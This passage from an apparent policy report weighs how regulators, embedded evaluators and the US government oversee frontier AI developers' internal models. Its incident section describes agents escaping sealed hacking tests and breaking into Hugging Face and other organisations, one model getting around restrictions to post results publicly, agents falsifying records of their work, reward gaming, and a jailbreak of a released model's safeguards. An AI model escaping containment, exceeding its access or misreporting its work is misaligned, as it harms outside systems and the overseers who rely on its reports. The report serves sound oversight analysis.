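Outside checks can also be slow. METR published its review of Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October and 5 November. Evaluators who already work inside the company should be faster because they would not have to negotiate access and learn the systems each time.

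#### What Anthropic and OpenAI have started

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. So far Anthropic has done more to keep its promise.

Anthropic said on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The six-person team has company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level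 access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. No other evaluator has such broad access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is a less convincing check. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

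OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that control them or their successors. Apollo will look for this in training, in tests and during internal use, which is the kind of investigation an official worried about Larch's missing logs would want.

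Apollo's access is limited to models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and it can speak only to staff OpenAI has selected, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Under further terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Given these terms, he seems to be right, but Apollo can at least explain publicly what it could not check.

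Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.

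#### Which checks the law requires

No US law requires the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its pilot supports its commitments under the accord. A narrow pilot may well be enough, because the accord's pledge is much vaguer than Altman's.

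The legal duties start later or cover less. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but the Code mainly concerns models for the European market. SB 53 and New York's amended act require no outside audit. Scott Singer and his co-authors wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, that California would need to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI.

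For now, California's best check may be to compare a developer's confidential summary with what evaluators publish about the same company. If METR reported a serious weakness in a company's monitoring and the next summary did not mention it, the science adviser would know to ask about it. This would cost the state almost nothing, but it would work only for companies that give evaluators access, and only on the subjects those evaluators choose or are allowed to study.

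Voluntary access can also affect what evaluators say. For its first assessment across several companies, METR examined the strongest internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the companies' consent. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. A regulator would want those comparisons, because they could show which company had fallen behind. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

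### Who can understand the report

Six METR staff are examining Anthropic, and six Apollo staff are working on one group of questions for OpenAI. California has one science adviser for the filings from every large developer.

If five to ten companies each sent a summary every quarter, the office would receive 20 to 40 a year, which one person could read. Judging them would take much more work. To find the faults that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, for example, a reader would need the full survey, some knowledge of survey design and a good understanding of AI research.

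The office has some specialist knowledge. Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* while at Oxford, now works there. But the state has to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for the few people who can do this work, and each company has hired another contributor to that report.

Neither New York nor the European Commission appears to have published how many people will review information about internal use. New York's office, which will begin work in January 2027, will at least have developers' fees to pay for staff and a parent department used to examining banks and insurers. The EU's AI Office receives more detailed documents than any state does, and the Commission can evaluate a model itself, which takes more technical skill than reading a summary.

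A small office could concentrate on checks that do not need a frontier AI researcher. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates audits of a model's behaviour from audits of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Auditing the model requires scarce specialists, and the results go out of date quickly. Many ordinary IT and security auditors could check access controls and logs, which change more slowly. The paper is about auditors who work for the company, but the same division would suit a regulator. For example, a security auditor could find gaps in Larch's logs even if they could not tell whether Larch was deceptive.

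That auditor would need to see the logs, but SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand them, so hiring alone would help California only modestly. Without analysis, the quarterly filings could become a box-ticking exercise, a risk that Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also identifies.

### What confidentiality protects and what it costs

Confidentiality keeps security details from thieves and misbehaving models. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies may also be more open with reviewers who agree to keep their findings confidential, because a frank answer is then less likely to end up in the news.

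Redactions can also make a report harder to check, as a dispute in November 2026 showed. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

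The redactions removed a lot of material. According to METR, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, this included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk. Outside researchers could read the conclusion but not test all the reasoning behind it.

California's summaries are less open still, because the public cannot read even the conclusions. Outsiders cannot spot a weak survey, compare companies, notice that a developer has dropped a safeguard or judge whether the emergency office is doing its job. If the science adviser overlooked a summary that described Larch's missing logs, people outside the office and the company might never find out.

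Much of this secrecy seems unnecessary. The case for it is strongest for security measures, staff vetting and research methods, and much weaker for whether a company assessed a model, when it did so, and what it concluded overall. METR's arrangement at Anthropic shows how a reviewer can keep the details confidential and still tell readers what kind of information is missing. A state office could do the same in a short public note on each summary.

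Delaying publication would remove another part of the problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies give auditors and regulators some information about internal models immediately and publish it a little later. News of a training run is most valuable to competitors before the model is announced. California could have kept any summary about Mythos confidential in March and published a redacted version after 7 April, when the model's existence was no longer secret.

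## How each approach would have handled the incidents of 2026

AI developers disclosed several serious failures of their internal models in 2026, and four of these failures are reasonable tests of reporting, approval and a stop power. Only California's reporting law was in force at the time, so the comparison covers what the New York and Illinois laws would have required had they applied.

### Four incidents and when people heard of them

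In July, agents running on two OpenAI models escaped a sealed hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released on 9 July, also took part. In its technical report, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

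Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July. But some of its staff had seen warning signs earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, responders found similar behaviour in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded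 that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

The GitHub incident involved a different OpenAI model, built to work alone for long periods. Staff told it to post the results of an experiment only to the company's internal chat, but it got around its restrictions and published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but contestants in a public competition had already seen the new method. Six later record entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. OpenAI described the episode publicly on 20 July, apparently at least ten weeks after it happened, as Transformer noted.

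Anthropic found its incidents only because it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises that were supposed to be sealed simulations. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside machines. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

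Much less is public about the Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal in June and opened non-public Medicare files. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, writes that this breach came to light after the one at Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch does not say when OpenAI found out or how many files the agent saw.

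| Incident | When it happened | Known harm | When the developer knew | When it told an authority | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Stolen credentials, code and limited internal data | 20 July, though some staff saw warning signs from late May | European Commission, by 23 July | 21 July |
| GitHub (OpenAI) | By about 11 May | A research result published against instructions | Soon afterwards | Not stated | 20 July |
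| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Stolen credentials, access to real data, malicious software on 15 machines | 23–24 July | Not stated; it told the partner that ran the tests and the affected organisations on 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare files (OpenAI) | June | An agent opened non-public health files | Not stated | OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU | After the Hugging Face disclosure, by 19 October |

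### Did state law require a report on Hugging Face?

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI doubted that the Hugging Face breach was reportable, and most of the definition that the three states share clearly supports that doubt. The agents injured nobody, nobody stole OpenAI's model weights, and nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion.

Only the category for deception that materially increases catastrophic risk could be argued either way. Herbosch says some of the agents falsified the records of their own work. The category excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, but this one was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably does not apply. OpenAI also called the breach a "warning shot" for the world, so it could not easily deny that the risk had grown. But breaking through a technical barrier is not the same as deceiving the people who built it, and OpenAI initially described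 the models as fixated on a narrow testing goal.

In its recommended amendments to SB 53, LawAI points out that public data do not show whether the research model was above the law's computing threshold. This gap probably matters less than it seems, because OpenAI says the model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach.

So Arnold's doubts were justified. The law does not clearly require a report, and a developer that did not report would have a respectable defence. California's government seems to see the problem. In Executive Order N-9-26, it asks state officials to recommend a new definition that covers loss of control, as in the Hugging Face breach.

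The other incidents fit the definition even less well. Anthropic's models were not trying to deceive Anthropic, which had wrongly told them that they had no internet access. OpenAI's long-running model also got a credential past a security scanner on another task, but it told its user what it was doing. No injury is known to have resulted from the Medicare case.

Other US laws leave most of this gap open. CNA explains that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not caused concrete harm. State data-breach laws might have required one of Anthropic's victims to notify people if the database held certain personal information. But an organisation that had not noticed the break-in could not have notified anyone until Anthropic told it.

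### Why OpenAI told the European Union

On 23 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face incident, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. That was three days after OpenAI made the connection, within the five days the Code of Practice allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission's enforcement powers were still ten days away, so OpenAI reported without the immediate threat of a fine. It may have felt bound by the law or by the Code it had signed, or may simply have wanted good relations with its future regulator.

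It is less certain whether the AI Act required the report. Herbosch explains that the Act borrows its definition of a serious incident from rules written for finished AI products. The nearest category is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. One of their examples is a model that copies out its own weights, which implies that the model can be the attacker. Herbosch finds this broader reading convincing, though the guidelines do not bind the courts.

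The research model's status is a further difficulty, because the Act mainly covers models placed on the EU market. Herbosch argues that Sol's involvement was enough to bring the incident within the Act, and that the report then had to cover the research model too. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called that model "pre-release", but on 28 July it clarified that the model was an internal prototype never intended for release. A hurried first report can mislead regulators about a fact that affects whether the law applies, so they need follow-up reports. LawAI points out that SB 53 makes these optional.

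In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information about their security incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists doubt the AI Act applies to tests before a model's release, but a Commission official argued that it can apply when a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. The Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

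### What reports would have changed

OpenAI's staff first saw unauthorised behaviour around 26 May, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. A quarterly summary would have had about an even chance of falling due between those dates (46 days out of 91). It probably would not have warned anyone, because the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, and whoever wrote the summary might not have known either.

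The GitHub posting is a better case for summaries. OpenAI knew about it and was already rebuilding its safeguards. A quarterly filing had roughly a three-in-four chance of falling due in the ten weeks before the company told the public. A candid filing could have described the incident, though California's law would not have required it.

Anthropic could not have reported breaches it had not found. At least one quarterly summary almost certainly fell due between April and 23 July, and even an honest one would have omitted all three breaches. LawAI therefore wants developers to have a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they cannot avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

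LawAI would also make a model's evasion of its developer's controls reportable when it happens, whether or not it causes harm. All of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents with a published account would then qualify, since LawAI's list also includes autonomous cyberattacks. Whether a report would have been due before the break-in at Hugging Face depends on the deadline and on who had to notice the problem. If the clock had started when the team noticed in late May, California's 15-day deadline would have passed around 10 June, a month before the break-in. If it had started with the alert of 27 June, the report would have been due on 30 June under New York's 72-hour deadline, but not until 12 July under California's, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

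Public disclosure did more good than a confidential filing could have. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start its review two days later, and Anthropic's victims learned of their breaches as a result. SB 53 does not let California share incident reports with other developers, so if OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might never have checked its tests.

### What approval would have changed

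The incidents at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three victims both began in tests, so a rule requiring approval only before staff put a model to practical work would not have applied to them. The approval system that *Certified Safe* proposes would have covered more, because officials would also have to approve the training run, its security and the testing plan.

An inspector might well have caught Anthropic's mistake. The test machines had a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about, and an inspector could have found it by trying to open a website. OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws, so an inspector would probably have passed that environment at first. But the authority could have made its permission conditional on containment and, if OpenAI had reported the failures in May or June, suspended it after them.

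Officials would have had more trouble judging the models themselves. After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this severe. An authority that relied on those audits would have had no warning either. An approval requirement would probably have covered the model in the GitHub case, which staff were already using in a limited way, but the existing tests had missed that problem too.

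A minimum standard for testing looks more useful here than a requirement to get permission for each model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that before the breach the company focused its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. When staff later ran an existing review system on a set of records from the incident, it flagged many dangerous actions. Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on samples of its test transcripts after the fact. A rule requiring developers to check that hacking tests are sealed off and to monitor them live would have addressed the weaknesses at both companies.

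### Whether a stop order would have come in time

A stop order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The break-in there ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not know its models were responsible until a week later. OpenAI stopped the hacking tests soon after the alert of 19 July, but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July. It shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. An order on 21 July might have brought some of these steps forward by a few days.

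A stop power exists to override decisions like the one on 27 June to let the test run continue. With a report due on 30 June, officials would have had 11 days to act before the break-in. But they might not have acted, because no outsider had suffered known damage yet, the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes incidents in structured testing.

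The power to order a halt would not have helped with Anthropic's breaches before 23 July, because nobody knew about them. Anthropic halted all its hacking tests that day. After the GitHub posting, OpenAI paused the model on its own initiative, so an authority could only have influenced when staff regained access.

In the table, (J) marks a judgement. The other answers follow from published dates or from the design of the rule.

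| Incident | Did US state law require a report? | Would a quarterly summary have warned anyone? | Would approval have covered the activity? | Would a stop power have come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably not, though the deception category is arguable (J) | Unlikely, because leaders had missed the meaning of the early signs (J) | Only if the rule covered training or testing | No on the actual dates; possibly if OpenAI had had to report the June alert (J) |
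| GitHub | Probably not (J) | Possibly, weeks before the public heard (J) | Probably, but the reviewer would likely have said yes (J) | Too late to prevent the posting; OpenAI paused the model itself |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Almost certainly not (J) | No, because Anthropic did not know | Only if the rule covered testing | No, because nobody knew until the review |
| Medicare files | Probably not, on the known harm (J) | Depends on when OpenAI found out | Depends on whether the agent was in training, testing or use | Depends on when OpenAI found out |

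### When developers stopped on their own

Both companies interrupted valuable work in 2026 without a government order. OpenAI first paused work after the GitHub posting and similar misbehaviour, by withdrawing the long-running model from its staff. After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let workloads resume one by one.

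OpenAI said it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks that August because of the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. The company said the new security work had caused great cost and delay, and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Some of Anthropic's pauses predate the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February after the model began to game its rewards. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff were creating the simulated tasks faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze,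 Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults.

After finding the three breaches, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In its August post, Anthropic credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting the investigation and showing that the test environments needed stronger isolation.

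Anthropic's February and April decisions are better evidence that voluntary restraint can work than OpenAI's larger pauses, because Anthropic made them before any public scandal. But the decisions are self-reported, and Anthropic described them only at the end of August. OpenAI's pauses followed a breach that the victim had already announced, so they show how the company acts under scrutiny more than in private.

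Restraint failed when people did not recognise what they saw, or did not tell anyone who could act on it. OpenAI's responders saw the problem on 27 June and let the run continue. At Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults in training environments as false alarms. An outside authority would help only if it saw the same evidence and judged it better than the companies did. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to start again, which could change under a law that gave an outside authority the power to order a stop.

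### What four cases cannot show about the rest

Four known cases would mean about five serious incidents in total if 80% eventually become public, but about forty if only 10% do. The four cases alone don't show which total is closer to the truth.

The incidents are also a poor sample because of how they came to light. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, the GitHub posting was public from the start, and Anthropic searched for tests in which a model had reached the internet. Outsiders found another case by following traces on a German wiki. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits made there between 11 May and 2 July by 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report about the case by September.

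All of these incidents left evidence outside the developer. A model that quietly sabotaged research or weakened the monitoring of its successor might leave evidence only on the developer's machines, so the disclosed cases probably overrepresent break-ins relative to harm that stays internal.

Anthropic's review is the only one of these disclosures that gives the total number of runs. It found that six of 141,006 runs had led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate covers only hacking tests at one company, with a model's usual safeguards switched off, and counts only the break-ins that reviewers recognised, so it can't be applied to internal use generally. Ordinary coding work could have a much lower rate and still produce more incidents, because there is so much more of it.

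Even the published accounts have gaps. OpenAI's July update mentions that models had used exposed credentials to enter "a few accounts" during other evaluations, but it does not describe these incidents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports. So the outside reviewers did not investigate the weeks in which staff missed the early signs.

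By late August, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures, according to LawAI. This run of disclosures doesn't prove that incidents are becoming more common, because everyone was looking harder after July. Regulators could estimate the number of hidden incidents much better if several developers searched their records in the same way and published how many runs they had checked, including when they found nothing.

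## What US control over model releases shows about approval

In June and July 2026 the US government came close to deciding when companies could release their most powerful models. It left internal use to the developers and to California's reporting law, apart from an exception for foreign staff. Those two months are the closest thing to a real trial of approval, since the other systems described so far exist only in proposals or inside a single company. But officials were improvising, dealt with only two developers, and were more worried about customers than employees, so only some of the lessons apply to internal use.

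### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details.

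The order calls this framework voluntary, and a clause provides that nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, secured the clause because he thought licensing would let the biggest companies capture their regulator, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

An earlier draft allowed 90 days for review, which industry representatives said would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Even 30 days can mean a longer wait for the public. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a broad release usually comes only after the partners have had access.

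Internal use does not trigger a review. A developer may ask whether a model still in development is covered, but it could use that model in-house for a year without telling the US government.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted security partners. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

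On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers.

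The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor. The researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that two weeks later Lutnick let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

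DW reports that Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to proactively look for security problems and address them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but refused harmless coding requests more often.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

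OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, around 20 partners got it that day, and the government had to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company said customers needed government clearance first.

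The administration cleared a broad launch on 7 July, according to a later Axios *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. OpenAI still objected to this kind of access process as a long-term default.

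These two cases illustrate different government powers. Anthropic launched without permission and lost its product three days later, much as it might have under a stop order. OpenAI waited for officials to give permission, as a developer would under an approval system.

### The secret framework and the accord that followed

The White House finished its framework by the August deadline but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials chose to share it confidentially with a few AI companies, as Rocco wrote for ARI in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when a coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*,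 noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

The White House changed direction in its September accord with six companies, which relies on internal controls and audits and has no approval step. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as deployment, so the accord covers some of the internal activity that the June order left out. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

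On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

### Was this licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that US control over model releases amounted to licensing. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government was deciding what standards models had to meet, who could have them early and when the public could have them, without explicit authority from Congress. It also argues that the export controls turned every later request into a threat. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to a rival that had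 refused to pause.

The administration relies on the order's wording, which makes participation voluntary and rules out using the relevant section to create a licence. An official also told Axios that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. In the administration's account, the export controls were a separate response to a specific danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem. A Commerce Department spokesman presented the two-week turnaround for Mythos 5 as proof of diligence.

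The think tank is right about the practical effect for these two launches, because a company that has just seen its main competitor lose a product used by hundreds of millions of people would find it hard to decline a request. The claim that a general licensing system now exists is harder to support, because Anthropic launched without permission, Commerce withdrew its controls within three weeks, and outsiders cannot tell whether the August framework makes companies wait for an answer.

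The two sides also agree more than their language suggests, since both want any power to restrict models to be set out in law. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and access to the courts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wanted any power to block deployments to follow a fair and transparent statutory process.

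### How long the companies waited

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days later than planned, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Both delays were far shorter than the months that drug reviews take, so the episode does not support the fear that approval must paralyse the industry.

It gives little reassurance about routine approval, though. Cabinet secretaries negotiated personally, and Anthropic talked with the government every day. Officials could hardly give that much attention to every model from every developer. The companies also didn't know how long they would have to wait. De Mooy points out that nobody had defined when the 30-day period started, what would justify an extension or what would happen when it ended. Even a short delay can disrupt a launch if nobody knows its length in advance, because customers and staff have to plan for a long one.

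In a hypothetical case, 200 researchers want to start using a new model, Larch, in week three. If internal use required approval, a 13-day wait would keep them on an older model until about week five. Their employer might accept that for one model, but the burden would be much greater if every significant update needed a new decision.

### What the government was looking for

Officials gave several reasons for the controls on Anthropic. One told Axios that the government was alarmed by the reported way around the model's safeguards, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report reprinted in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted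 to foreign military intelligence*. Semafor reported another concern, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China.

Each reason calls for a different remedy. Anthropic could improve a filter or drop a partner, but it could not make the government's computers more secure. Because the government had not published its criteria, Anthropic had to find out through negotiations which concern it needed to address. The later decision to let about 100 institutions use Mythos 5 had the same defect, since the government did not publish how it chose them.

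### Whether officials understood the evidence

The public evidence suggests that the original finding was weak grounds for a worldwide shutdown. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper and said "it's not a jailbreak", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. More than 150 security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

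Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, and officials may have had classified evidence they could not share. But Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department already employed people who could judge the claim, and the problem was that nothing obliged Lutnick to wait for their opinion.

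The June dispute shows less about approval of internal use. Fable 5's filters are supposed to stop outside users from misusing it. Before Larch got access to its developer's training code, a reviewer would need to know whether monitors could catch it misbehaving and which employees could switch those monitors off. CAISI might be good at assessing that too, but the dispute did not test whether it is.

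### Room for favour and for appeal

The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a disagreement over military uses of AI, and the administration and the company were fighting over that label in federal court. A month later OpenAI got through its review with a limited launch and no shutdown.

That contrast does not prove favouritism, because OpenAI agreed to limit its release and Anthropic did not. The Center for American Progress describes only hypothetical abuses. A president might give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or hold back a company whose competitor his family had invested in. The weakness is that the criteria were secret, so outsiders could not rule such motives out.

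A court could have examined the reasons, but the order gives companies no right they can enforce against the government. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also exempts the department's decisions from the law companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, although they can still bring constitutional claims. In its two public statements, Anthropic described complying and negotiating, and did not mention a lawsuit. Under the emergency power that ARI proposes, the government would have had to go to court by 15 June or let the order lapse.

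### Which faults a statute could remove

Critics of approval can fairly cite the events of June and July, but several of the worst problems arose because the government acted without a law written for the purpose. The table separates those from the problems that any approval system would have, though its answers are judgements.

| Problem in June and July | Could a statute fix it? | How it would apply to internal use |
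|---|---|---|
| Secret criteria | Mostly. Congress could require public thresholds and keep the test methods classified | Developers would need to know which changes in access require a new decision |
| No fixed deadline | Yes. De Mooy would let the release go ahead when time runs out | Automatic permission would be riskier for a use that could cause permanent harm |
| Little chance of appeal | Yes, through written reasons and court review | Appeals would matter more, because the public might never hear of a refusal |
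| Room for political favour | Partly. An independent agency and published reasons would limit it | Officials could threaten a company's research in private |
| Waiting | No. Approval always involves some | The wait would also hold up safety research |
| Uncertain technical evidence | No, though money and expert staff would help | Reviewers would have to judge monitoring and staff access as well as the model |
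| Advantage for large companies | Partly. Publication would help smaller developers | Less serious, because only a few companies train frontier models |

So the episode is strong evidence against letting political officials approve models at their discretion, but much weaker evidence against the kind of licence *Certified Safe* describes, with agreed tests and an expert board. Ball's objection that one authority would hold too much power applies to both.

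Improvising also let officials restrict Fable 5 within three days of its launch and lift the controls once they were satisfied. Under a statute, a licensing agency with formal procedures might have taken longer to do either.

### Foreign staff inside Anthropic

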